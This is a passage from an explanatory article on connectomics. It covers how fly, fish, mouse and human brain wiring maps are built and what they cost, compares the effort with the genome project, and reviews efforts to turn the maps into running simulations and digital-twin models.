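People then correct the tracing. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces and sometimes joins two neurons together. Wrong joins are harder to undo. Gerald Rubin, a senior member of the Janelia project, recalls that the proofreaders would therefore ask the programmers for a "less greedy" version of the software. Berg and colleagues estimate that proofreading took 44 person-years, or about half an hour for each of the 166,691 neurons.

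They call the result fully proofread, but it doesn't include every connection. Proofreaders checked all fragments with more than 100 synaptic connections, but left many smaller twigs unattached to any neuron. The map identifies the neurons at both ends of only 40.1% of the connections. This explains why news reports put the number of connections at more than 300 million, while Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, count 125 million. If the twigs went missing more or less at random, the map would still show which connections are strong or weak, but it would be misleading if some types of neuron had lost many more twigs than others.

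The last step is labelling the neurons. Electron microscope images show a neuron's shape but very little of its chemistry, so a program predicts each neuron's transmitter from the images. Without these predictions, the map would not show whether a neuron excites or inhibits the neurons it signals to. Researchers also sort neurons into types by shape and connections, and Berg and colleagues found 11,691 types.

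### Swelling the tissue and colouring the neurons

Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue so that researchers can use a light microscope. They soak the tissue in the ingredients of a swellable polymer, anchor the tissue's molecules to the polymer and add water, which makes the polymer swell and pull the molecules apart evenly. A light microscope normally can't separate two points less than about 250 nanometres apart. If the tissue grows to twenty times its original length in every direction, points that were 15 nanometres apart end up 300 nanometres apart.

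Zanichelli and colleagues report that this method has resolved details of about 20 nanometres, enough to trace all the neurons in a sample of mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer. Labels attached to particular proteins also survive the swelling, so the same images can show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. One drawback is that twentyfold growth in each direction multiplies the volume by 8,000, so a mouse brain of about half a cubic centimetre would fill four litres. Other light microscopes have imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that combining this speed with fine detail still needs work.

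Protein barcodes make tracing neurons easier. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the research non-profit E11 Bio developed sets of proteins that coloured antibodies can stain, giving each neuron a distinct colour. Twenty proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations. If a thin branch disappears at a damaged spot, software can look for the same combination on the other side, whereas with electron microscope images it has to rely on the branch's shape.

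However, neurons can make these proteins only while they are alive. Researchers can deliver the necessary genes to a living mouse's brain, but human brains are donated after death. Barcodes could therefore make a mouse map much cheaper without doing the same for a human one.

### The maps so far

Rubin was a student at a British laboratory in 1971. His colleagues there had bought a giant computer to trace the nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long. After about two years, they realised that the computer was far too weak, so they printed the images as photographs and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. They published the map in 1986.

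The table also lists the main maps made since then. The figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues; Berg and colleagues; Januszewski and Jain; Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, 2024); and *Fish1* (2025).

| Map | Size | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, whole nervous system | About 300 neurons, 10,000 synapses | Complete, with about ten datasets |
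| Female fly, brain | 139,255 neurons, 54.5 million synapses | Proofread |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,691 neurons, 125 million synapses | Proofread |
| Larval zebrafish, brain and upper spinal cord | Over 180,000 cell bodies, 30 million synapses | Traced by software, proofreading under way |
| Mouse, 1 mm³ of visual cortex | About 120,000 neurons, 523 million synapses | Small fraction proofread; 0.2% of the brain |
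| Human, about 1 mm³ of temporal cortex | About 16,000 neurons | 104 neurons proofread; 0.00007% of the brain |

The female fly map began with Bock's images. Software traced the neurons, and fly laboratories around the world corrected the tracings of those they wanted to study. Teams at Princeton and Cambridge did most of the remaining proofreading, with help from volunteers.

The male map appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, and Januszewski and Jain describe it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. They also mention a recently released map of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, and a map of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain, which researchers combined with other data to model how the fish learns.

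The zebrafish map will probably be the next complete one. The *Fish1* researchers imaged fluorescent labels with a light microscope before putting the same fish under an electron microscope, so they could see directly whether a labelled neuron was excitatory or inhibitory instead of predicting it. Harvard University, which released the data with Google, counts 26,915 excitatory and 14,510 inhibitory cells among 187,053 cell bodies, so most cells have neither label. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described the fully proofread map as upcoming.

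The mouse sample came from an animal that had watched videos while researchers recorded its neurons. Superinteressante's *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero* reports that the team cut the cubic millimetre into 25,000 slices and produced 1.6 petabytes of data (1.6 million gigabytes). The work took more than 150 scientists seven years. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times the size of the sample.

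### Why researchers make the comparison

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and finished two years early. Its goal was to read human DNA, a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters of four kinds. The project cost about $2.7 billion, or roughly 90 cents a letter.

The word "connectome" dates from 2005, according to Agencia SINC's *El conectoma avanza, pero el cerebro sigue siendo un sistema inabarcable*, and its inventors modelled it on "genome". The parallel implies that a connectome should be complete. Just as a genome is all of an organism's DNA, a connectome is the wiring of a whole nervous system, or at least a whole brain. Dorkenwald and colleagues used that standard to decide whether their own map counted as a connectome.

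The genome project also inspired the BRAIN Initiative, which President Barack Obama announced in 2013 with about $110 million for its first year. But its main aim was to develop tools for studying the brain in action, and no particular map or measurement would have completed the initiative. The neuroscientist Donald Stein objected to paying for new methods before specifying exactly what they would measure.

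The comparison does work well in one respect. The genome project read DNA from several people and joined the pieces, so the result matched none of them exactly. It was still useful for studying everyone, because human genomes are nearly identical. Tooby and Cosmides similarly assume that people share evolved programs when they look for a universal human nature.

Evidence from fly brains supports a version of this assumption. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the male fly's neurons to a cell type in earlier maps from other flies. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the number of cells of each type and the strong connections in the female brain they mapped largely agreed with an earlier partial map of another female's brain. A map of one fly's brain is therefore a good guide to the brains of other flies. Nobody knows whether human brains match as closely, because researchers have no two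 human maps to compare.

### What a human map would cost

Supporters also hope that mapping will become cheaper, as sequencing did. Rubin, who helped lead the sequencing of the fly genome, told The Economist that many scientists thought in 1990 that sequencing animal genomes would always be too expensive.

The next table compares costs and estimates. The worm and zebrafish figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and are in 2025 dollars. The other costs per neuron are totals divided by the number of neurons.

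| Map | Cost per neuron | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, 1986 | $16,500 | Estimate for the original map |
| Part of a fly brain, 2020 | $1,600 | At least $40 million, 25,000 neurons |
| Larval zebrafish | About $100 | Estimate for recent projects |
| Mouse, Wellcome's forecast | $100–300 | $7.2–21.3 billion, 70 million neurons |
| Mouse, Rubin's forecast | $7 | About $500 million |
| Mouse, Asimov Press' forecast | $1.40 | $100 million |
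| Human, at the genome project's cost | $0.06 | About $5 billion in 2021 dollars, 86 billion neurons |

The fly figure probably overstates the cost of tracing. *The Most Complete Brain Map Ever Is Here* says that the map took 12 years, and much of that time went into developing the method. The zebrafish figure may be too low, because proofreading isn't finished. Still, the cost per neuron has clearly fallen, by a factor of about 165 between the worm and the fish.

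Forecasts for mapping the mouse brain differ mainly in how much proofreading they assume. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, and the whole project could take 17. Asimov Press recounts these figures and argues that expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google, now make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

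Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest software has cut important errors at least tenfold, which should reduce the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. If so, the total would be $400–600 million based on Wellcome's own imaging figure, close to Rubin's forecast. Reaching $100 million would also require much cheaper imaging, and nobody has yet shown that expansion microscopy can provide this for a whole brain at the necessary resolution.

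PATHFINDER's speed raises another doubt. According to Asimov Press, PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour. At that rate, a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours. Many computers could share this work, but if each hour also required an hour of a person's time, any wage above about $13 an hour would use up the entire $100 million.

Rubin hopes that a team of 50, the size of the one that mapped the fly, will be enough for a mouse. At the male fly project's rate of half an hour per neuron, 50 people would need about 370 years to proofread a mouse's 70 million neurons. To finish in five years, they would have to work more than 70 times faster, and mouse neurons are larger than fly neurons.

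A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion. To match the genome project's inflation-adjusted cost, the price would have to fall to about 6 cents per neuron, or 3 cents without the adjustment. Going from $100 to 6 cents is a reduction by a factor of about 1,700, ten times the improvement from the worm to the fish. Even if Asimov Press is right about the mouse, the cost per neuron would have to fall by another factor of 25.

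Counting by neuron also makes the human project look easier than it is, because much of the work depends on the volume of tissue, and a human brain has more than twice as much volume per neuron as a mouse brain. A $100 million mouse map would cost about $200,000 per cubic millimetre. At that price, a human map would cost nearly $300 billion. To match the cost of the genome project, the price would have to fall to about $3,500 per cubic millimetre. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the images alone would take up at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion terabytes. Storing them at $10 a terabyte would cost $20 billion, though compression might reduce this to under $200 million.

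A human map may still be possible. Sequencing costs fell further than most people expected, and mapping has improved quickly now that software does most of the tracing. But the genome project could finish within its budget because its technology was already close to what it needed, whereas a human connectome depends on several improvements that nobody has demonstrated at scale.

### Where the comparison fails

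A genome is a finite string, so geneticists agreed on what would count as finishing and can say exactly how much is missing. The Human Genome Project announced its completion in 2003 with about 92% of the genome read. More than 300 gaps remained in 2009 and 160 in 2015. Researchers published a gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y in 2022 and completed the Y in 2023, two decades after the announcement.

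It is less clear when a wiring map is finished than when a genome is. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports that the number of neurons mapped in the female fly rose from 127,978 to 139,255 between two releases, mostly because the later one added light-sensitive cells in the eyes. Researchers can agree that those cells belong in the map. It is harder to say when the connections are complete, since even the finished male map leaves about 60% of the detected connections without a known neuron at one end or the other.

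A person's DNA sequence also stays nearly the same throughout life, and a laboratory that makes a mistake can take another blood sample. A brain, however, forms and loses synapses as it learns, and mapping its wiring destroys it. A connectome therefore records the wiring at one moment, and researchers can't map the same brain again a year later to see what changed.

Individual differences make brains harder to compare than genomes. Geneticists can line up two people's DNA letter by letter and list the differences. Researchers can partly do the same with fly neurons, because most have a recognisable counterpart in another fly. But according to International Business Times, one neuron in the female map was missing from one side of the male's brain, and researchers will probably need dozens more maps to measure normal variation. The main neurons of the mushroom body, which flies use to learn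 about smells, vary especially widely. A human brain has vast numbers of similar cells of each type, so a cell in one person's brain may have no counterpart in another's.

This is less of a problem for evolutionary psychologists, because they want only the shared design. But a map of one brain would not separate that design from what the person had learned. If the kin detection system exists, each person's brain should contain both the mechanism for estimating kinship and its stored results for that person's siblings. Researchers can't yet map one human brain, and they would have to compare many to find out which connections belong to the mechanism.

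The comparison fails most badly for circuit logic, because nobody has agreed on what to count. Two researchers could accept all the same experiments and still disagree about whether the kinship estimator is one mechanism or three, with a separate one for each clue, or whether anger is one program or several others using the welfare trade-off ratio. Without an agreed unit, it makes no sense to ask whether psychologists have described 1% of human nature or half of it, or what describing the rest would cost.

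Cell types are the closest thing connectomics has to a standard unit, and researchers are still revising them. When researchers matched the female map with the earlier partial one, they revised more than 44% of the cell types. When Berg and colleagues added the male map, they revised only about 4% of the female map's neurons. Agreement is improving because researchers can compare the same kinds of cell in several brains. Psychologists have nothing similar to compare when they disagree about where one mental mechanism ends and another begins.

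### What the finished genome did and did not explain

The completed genome made many kinds of research much easier. Scientists could look up a stretch of DNA instead of spending years finding it. The sequence has also helped them identify mutations behind cancers and other diseases and work out how species are related.

It did not show how those stretches of DNA work. Researchers still had to find where genes begin and end, when cells use them and what the resulting proteins do, and they haven't finished. Humans turned out to have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, roughly as many as the worm *C. elegans*, so the number of genes explains little of the difference between the human nervous system and the worm's, which has about 300 neurons. Some diseases come from a fault in a single gene, but traits such as height and the risk of schizophrenia depend on many variants, most of which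 have tiny effects. Geneticists found these variants by comparing very large groups of people, which they could not have done with only one reference sequence.

Connectomes are likely to be useful in a similar way. Rubin says that theorists used to ask how a brain could work, and now have to explain how a brain with a particular wiring diagram could work. Researchers can use the map to rule out some explanations and to find experiments to try on particular neurons. Nuno da Costa, who worked on the mouse map, compares it to the circuit diagram of a broken radio.

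A map would help less with a question such as why someone forgives a brother but not a colleague. Neurons are not labelled by function, and a researcher who had never thought of a "kinship index" would be unlikely to notice one among billions of cells. Behavioural work would have to propose the index first, and the wiring could then help to test it. If signals about a mother's care and about years of shared residence met in one group of neurons, and that group influenced both helping and sexual disgust, this would support a single kinship index, which the sibling correlations could not establish.

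### The Human Brain Project

The best-known goal of the European Union's Human Brain Project was to simulate the human brain on a supercomputer, which is much more ambitious than mapping it. The project ran from 2013 to 2023 with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

Neuroscientists objected almost immediately. In 2014 more than 150 of them threatened to boycott the project, partly because its leaders had moved research on thought and behaviour out of the core programme. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist, called large-scale simulation of the brain radically premature. The project replied that simulation was a target and that most of the benefits would come from the technology built along the way. In 2015, after a review, a 22-member board replaced the three-person committee that had run the project under Henry Markram.

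The project ended without a working simulation of a human brain. It did produce brain atlases, software and EBRAINS, a shared set of research tools and data that outlasted it. These are useful, but they are not what made the project famous, and people a journalist asked in 2019 struggled to name a major contribution it had made.

Poor management explains some of this, so the project's failure doesn't show that every large plan to study the brain will fail. In the genome project, sequencing centres could divide the genome between them, and anyone could check whether a centre had read its share. The Human Brain Project brought together more than 100 institutions without an agreed measure of how much of the brain they had reproduced. Fly researchers have a better record because they promised only a wiring diagram of one small nervous system, which other laboratories can download and correct.

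## Turning a wiring diagram into a running model

A connectome can show that one neuron makes 100 synapses onto another, but not what the receiving neuron will do when a signal arrives. To run the map as a model, researchers have to add a rule for how neurons respond to input, a strength for each synapse, and a sign for each connection (whether it excites or inhibits). They also have to choose which neurons to stimulate and which to read as the model's output. Images of dead tissue reveal little of this, so researchers get the rest from other experiments, assumptions, or training the model on a task.

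### A neuron as two equations

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one of the simplest rules that produces spikes. It ignores the cell's shape and tracks only its voltage, the electrical difference between the inside and the outside of the cell. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down, and when they stop it leaks back towards a resting value. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, gave every neuron in a fly's brain the same two equations:

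dv/dt = (V₀ − v + g) / τₘ

dg/dt = −g / τₛ

v is the voltage and dv/dt is the rate at which it changes. V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts (mV), and V₀ − v is the leak, which pulls the voltage back harder the further it rises above rest. g is the input from other neurons, also in mV. The time constant τₘ, 20 milliseconds (ms), sets how slowly the voltage follows its input. The lower equation describes how the input fades. Its time constant τₛ is 5 ms, so about 37% of the input is left after 5 ms.

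When a neuron fires, g changes 1.8 ms later in each neuron it connects to, by 0.275 mV for every synapse between them. An excitatory neuron adds this amount and an inhibitory neuron subtracts it. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches −45 mV. Its voltage then returns to −52 mV, its g returns to zero, and it can't respond to input for 2.2 ms.

Suppose an excitatory neuron makes 100 synapses onto a resting neuron and fires twice, 10 ms apart. Each spike adds 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV to g. The table shows the receiving neuron's state from when the first spike arrives.

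| Time | Input g | Voltage v |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 27.5 mV | −52.0 mV |
| 5 ms | 10.1 mV | −48.2 mV |
| 10 ms, just before the second spike arrives | 3.7 mV | −47.7 mV |
| 10 ms, just after it arrives | 31.2 mV | −47.7 mV |
| 13.1 ms | 16.9 mV | −45.0 mV (fires) |

One spike alone would have raised the voltage only to about −47.7 mV. The neuron fires because another spike arrives before that rise has leaked away. If an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses had acted at the same moment as the later spike, g would have been 13.75 mV lower, and the voltage would have peaked near −46.2 mV, below the threshold. By the same arithmetic, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 synapses to fire a resting neuron.

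### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Shiu and colleagues asked whether a model built from the wiring could carry a signal from the sugar-sensing neurons to MN9, and whether it would use the same cells as a real fly. They took 127,400 neurons from an early release of the female fly map and filled in what the map lacked as follows.

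| Ingredient | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections and synapse counts | Measured in images of one fly's brain |
| Sign of each neuron | Inferred from the transmitter that a program predicted from the images; glutamate counted as inhibitory |
| Resting voltage, threshold, time constants and delay | One value for every neuron, from earlier fly research |
| Firing without input | Zero for every neuron |
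| Strength of one synapse | One value for every synapse, tuned by the researchers |
| Cell shape, electrical synapses, hunger, slow chemical signals | Left out |

The only number they adjusted was the strength of a synapse, which they set to 0.275 mV so that sugar neurons firing 100 times a second would drive MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9's response to sugar was therefore fitted, not predicted. The model's predictions concern which other neurons respond, which of them MN9 depends on, and what happens with other tastes.

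The real wiring matters to the result. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 for the real map. The comparison somewhat favours the real map, because they had tuned the synapses to suit it, but the gap is very large.

To find the neurons that link the sugar neurons to MN9, they activated the 200 neurons that responded most strongly to sugar, one at a time, and then silenced each one while the sugar neurons were firing. They found 47 neurons that responded to sugar and could drive MN9. Silencing any one of 14 of these cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth. Earlier experiments on live flies had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger the proboscis. All ten responded in the model, and eight activated MN9.

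The two misses have likely explanations. One type, Phantom, inhibits another inhibitory neuron, so activating Phantom in a real fly probably frees MN9 from inhibition. In the model, neurons fire only when something excites them, so there is no inhibition to lift. The other type, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, slow chemical signals that the model leaves out.

The largest test covered 106 types of neuron, which the researchers switched on with light in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly lift its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 95% of the types, though predicting "no lift" for every type would have scored 87%. The more impressive result is that it found 10 of the 14 types that work, with only one false alarm.

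Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% matched the experiments, or 84% excluding the 106-type screen. They don't trust the model's exact firing rates and recommend comparing conditions instead, such as sugar with and without a bitter taste.

A few surprising predictions are stronger evidence for the model than either percentage. Other researchers had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would inhibit feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, would not block the response to strong sugar. Flies behaved as predicted in both respects.

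In the circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate the cell, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both would. Recordings of the cell's activity confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

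### Training the unknown numbers on a task

Real neurons differ, so giving every neuron in a model the same properties is convenient but wrong. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues instead used training to set these properties. Their model of the motion-detecting part of the fly's visual system has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. The fly's eye has a very regular structure, so they took the wiring from maps of small regions and repeated it across 721 columns.

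The researchers had to estimate 734 numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each cell type, and a synapse strength for each pair of connected types. Within a pair, a connection with ten synapses was always twice as strong as one with five. Without the map, they would have had to estimate more than a million.

For training, they fed video clips into the model's light-sensing cells. A small separate network, the decoder, used the activity of the model's neurons to estimate how each part of the picture was moving, and a learning algorithm adjusted the free parameters to reduce the error. The decoder received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the fly network had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings from real neurons.

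They trained 50 versions and compared the best ten with 26 published studies of real flies. The median of the ten models correctly predicted whether cells respond to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 are the first cells to respond to the direction of motion, and largely reproduced how these cells detect it. One of the models' errors was in how Tm4, a cell that feeds into T5, responds to brief flashes.

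Lappalainen and colleagues then tested versions of the model with parts removed, and found that accurate predictions about direction required both the detailed wiring map and training on the task. Models with the real wiring but random values for the free parameters still separated brighter from darker but did poorly on direction. Models that were trained but had only a rough map of which cell types connect to which predicted activity poorly.

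One type of T4 cell prefers upward motion in real flies, but only some of the 50 trained networks reproduced this preference. In the others, the cell preferred downward motion or neither direction. The networks with the correct preference had the lowest average error on the task, but by a small margin (5.297, compared with 5.316 and 5.357).

The task corresponds to Marr's top level, the problem to be solved, so researchers can use this method only where they already know the problem. Decades of experiments support the view that this part of the fly's brain detects motion, and a computer can score an estimate of motion frame by frame. It would be much harder to write a score for a task such as identifying one's siblings.

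### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, showed a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, and eats. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with 91% behaviour accuracy. Shiu, who now works at Eon, had reported the same percentage for the model of a brain without a body. Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), gives no separate accuracy test for the fly in the video.

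The technical account is much more careful than the announcement. Eon's team connected the Shiu and Lappalainen models to NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that other researchers had built from an X-ray scan of a fly. The brain and body exchanged signals every 15 ms. The table separates what the brain models did from what the engineers supplied.

| Behaviour | From the brain models | From the engineers |
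|---|---|---|
| Walking | Activity of a neuron type called oDN1 set the speed | A controller trained to imitate real flies moved the legs |
| Turning | Activity of two neuron types, DNa01 and DNa02, set the turn | A hand-chosen rule converted firing into turning |
| Cleaning the antennae | Touch neurons activated neurons that trigger cleaning | Virtual dust switched on the touch neurons, and a controller produced the movements |
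| Eating | Taste neurons activated MN9 | A rule converted MN9's firing into feeding movements |
| Seeing | The visual model passed its activity to the brain model | Vision had little effect on behaviour |
| Escaping | Neurons for approaching objects activated escape neurons | Nobody had connected escape to the body |

Eon Systems compares this arrangement to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how much of the behavior comes from outside the brain model. The brain model could signal when to walk or clean, but it didn't compute how to move the six legs.

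The Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that supports brain emulation, makes this criticism in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body with built-in walking and cleaning can hide a bad brain model, because almost any signal, even a random one, might produce what looks like fly behaviour. Eon's account does not report an obvious check, which would be to replace the connectome with a shuffled one and see whether the fly still reached the food.

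The fly in the video also combined a brain map from one fly, a body from another and a visual system pieced together from other maps, whereas "upload" suggests a copy of a particular animal. Andregg acknowledged that it could not form long-term memories. Eon's team accurately describes it as a platform for research and demonstration. The evidence that wiring predicts feeding and cleaning still comes from the earlier experiments by Shiu and colleagues.

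### A brain and nerve cord without training

An October 2026 preprint by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, centers on the shuffled comparison that Eon's account lacks. They used a map of a different female fly that includes the nerve cord, which contains the neurons that drive the legs. Their model had 172,433 neurons and kept all of Shiu's values. As a control, they gave each neuron random partners while keeping its sign and number of connections.

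They first tested 15 pathways with known functions, using success criteria written down in advance. Seven passed. In general, a pathway worked if it supplied at least about 2% of its target's input synapses. Two of the passes, both for steering, are weak evidence because the criterion was more leg activity on the stimulated side. In the simulated body, this turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Real steering neurons seem to work partly by reducing leg activity, which is impossible in a network that has no activity before stimulation.

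Escape failed for another reason. A neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's jump partly through an electrical junction with a motor neuron, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When Minnick and colleagues added the junction by hand, the signal reached the motor neuron.

The sugar pathway barely passed. MN9 fired at 1.9 Hz when the sugar neurons fired at 200 Hz, but not at all when they fired at 100 Hz, the rate Shiu and colleagues had used to tune their model. Both studies used the same equations and synapse strength, and only the map had changed. This may be partly because the software missed many synapses in the new map. For one class of memory neurons, it found only about a fifth as many output synapses as an earlier map had shown. A synapse strength tuned on one connectome may therefore be wrong for another.

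Minnick and colleagues then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and let it search for 32 sources of odour in nine walled arenas.

| Condition | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Real wiring | 95% |
| Rewired network | 18% |
| Real wiring without the mushroom body | 11% |
| Random walk | 7% |

A rule written by the researchers, rather than the connectome, did the navigating in these results. The rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right to calculate the turn. The mushroom body supplied a single number, the valence, which determined whether the fly turned towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. In another arena with three odour sources, the researchers held this number constant. Flies without a mushroom body then reached all three sources, and rewired flies reached 2.55 on average. The real wiring helped the fly find odours mainly by keeping the valence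 high enough, which a fixed number did almost as well. Minnick and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't show that the connectome computes the turn.

The researchers also tried to train the simulated flies to avoid an odour. In real flies, a punishment weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body that were active when it arrived, so the fly learns to avoid the odour it was smelling. The simulated flies did start to avoid the odour after training, but so did flies that had received the punishment without any odour. This happened because about two-thirds of the memory neurons kept firing whether or not there was an odour, whereas only 5–10% of them respond to a given odour in a real fly. To fix this, the researchers had to make a correction that did not come from the wiring map, cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its strength. After that, only the flies that had received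 the odour and the punishment together learned to avoid the odour.

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

No complete wiring diagram of a mammalian brain exists, so the Blue Brain Project, which Henry Markram founded in Switzerland in 2005, inferred the wiring statistically. Its researchers filled a virtual block of rat cortex with detailed models of neurons and placed synapses according to where the cells' branches came close together. In 2015 they published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons. A reviewer of *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, which describes a later, larger version, called it a step forward but wrote that most of the limitations raised in an earlier review remained, though the researchers now acknowledged them better.

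In November 2025, the University of Electro-Communications (2025) and the Allen Institute announced a much larger simulation, covering the whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The model divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments with separate voltages, whereas a neuron in Shiu's model has only one compartment. According to GeekWire (2025), Fugaku needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, said that such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

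Earlier models had already reached similar or larger numbers of neurons, but their neurons were far simpler. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an older model of a mouse-sized cortex, with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron, or about 50 billion synapses in all. It also describes a network of 1.86 billion neurons that took about 41 minutes to simulate one second. Simulations keep getting bigger, and *CerebroSim* (2026) describes one at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, which roughly matches some estimates for the human brain.

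Researchers built the Fugaku model from databases of measurements of mouse cell types and the pathways between brain regions, but not from a synapse-by-synapse map. The main result they announced was that the simulation could run at this size and speed. GeekWire's report mentions no comparison with activity recorded from a living mouse, and Arkhipov warned that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

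The model's connections don't change with experience, and it leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond. It also has only a rough version of the signals from the senses, and an animation from the Allen Institute shows the cortex at rest. The rough sensory input makes it hard to test the model as Shiu and colleagues tested theirs, by giving it a particular taste or touch and checking which cells respond. The university's announcement suggested using the model to study epilepsy, Alzheimer's disease and consciousness, but the researchers told GeekWire that tracing the course of a disease would take much more work.

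### How far this is from human cognition

The human cortex has about 21 billion neurons, according to GeekWire, roughly 2,000 times as many as the Fugaku model. Faster computers may well close that gap. Working out what input to give a human model and how to interpret its output will be harder. Fly researchers know which neurons sense sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, and they can breed flies in which light activates a single type of cell. To run the kinship estimator on a human connectome, researchers would need to know which neurons fire when a child watches its mother nurse a baby, and which ones make an adult willing to give up a kidney. Nobody knows either, and most of the experiments that answered such questions in flies would be unethical in people.

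The timescales also differ. Shiu and colleagues simulated one second at a time, and each of Minnick's searches lasted at most 20 seconds, but the kinship estimator is supposed to keep count over a whole childhood. A model with fixed synapses and no other lasting memory could not do this, however many neurons it had. It would need rules for how synapses change with experience. Even in the fly, where researchers already know which synapses to weaken, researchers still had to correct the wiring before the model learned properly.

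Researchers can't yet check a complete model cell by cell, even for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once in any species. It is also extremely rare to have both recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. So although the fly models have passed tests on particular pathways, mostly for reflexes and simple perception, most of their neurons remain unchecked.

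## Fitting models to brain recordings and human choices

Researchers who start from a wiring map have to work out what the neurons do with their inputs. Others start by recording what a brain or a person does in many situations. They then train a flexible model to predict the recordings and look inside it for a mechanism. This approach doesn't require a connectome or a theory of what the brain evolved to do, but it does require a lot of data, and the mechanism researchers find may not be the one the brain uses.

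Many of these are foundation models, large models that learn from a broad collection of data and then need much less data to adapt to a new task. Large language models are the best-known examples.

### A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex

A digital twin is a model fitted to data from a particular brain to predict its responses. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang, Fahey and colleagues made digital twins of the mouse visual cortex. They recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice. Each mouse watched videos on a screen with its head fixed in place, but it could walk on a treadmill. A microscope filmed its cortex through a window in the skull, and a gene the mice carried made their excitatory neurons glow more brightly when they fired. According to Stanford's *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (2025),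 the videos included clips from action films such as *Mad Max*, because mice see movement better than detail.

The model takes in the video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil width, and predicts the activity of each recorded neuron over time. One part of the model uses eye position to work out what the mouse could see, and another uses running speed and pupil width to estimate the animal's state. Both feed the core, which calculates 512 features at each place in the picture, describing what is there and how it is moving. The last part, the readout, assigns each neuron one place in the picture and 512 weights. To predict the neuron's activity, it multiplies each feature at that place by its weight and adds the results. Training adjusts all four parts to bring the predictions closer to the recordings.

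Wang and colleagues trained a single core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. They froze the core and fitted only the other three parts to each of four new mice. If the core had learned something general about mouse vision, a short recording from a new animal should be enough to fit those parts.

They scored the models by the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Neurons respond a little differently each time a mouse sees the same clip, so the researchers divided this correlation by the highest that any model could achieve. With the shared core, less than 30 minutes of video was enough for the median neuron's score to pass 0.65 in all four mice. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. A score of 0.65 suggests that the twin accounts for about 42% (0.65 squared) of the variation that a perfect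 model could predict.

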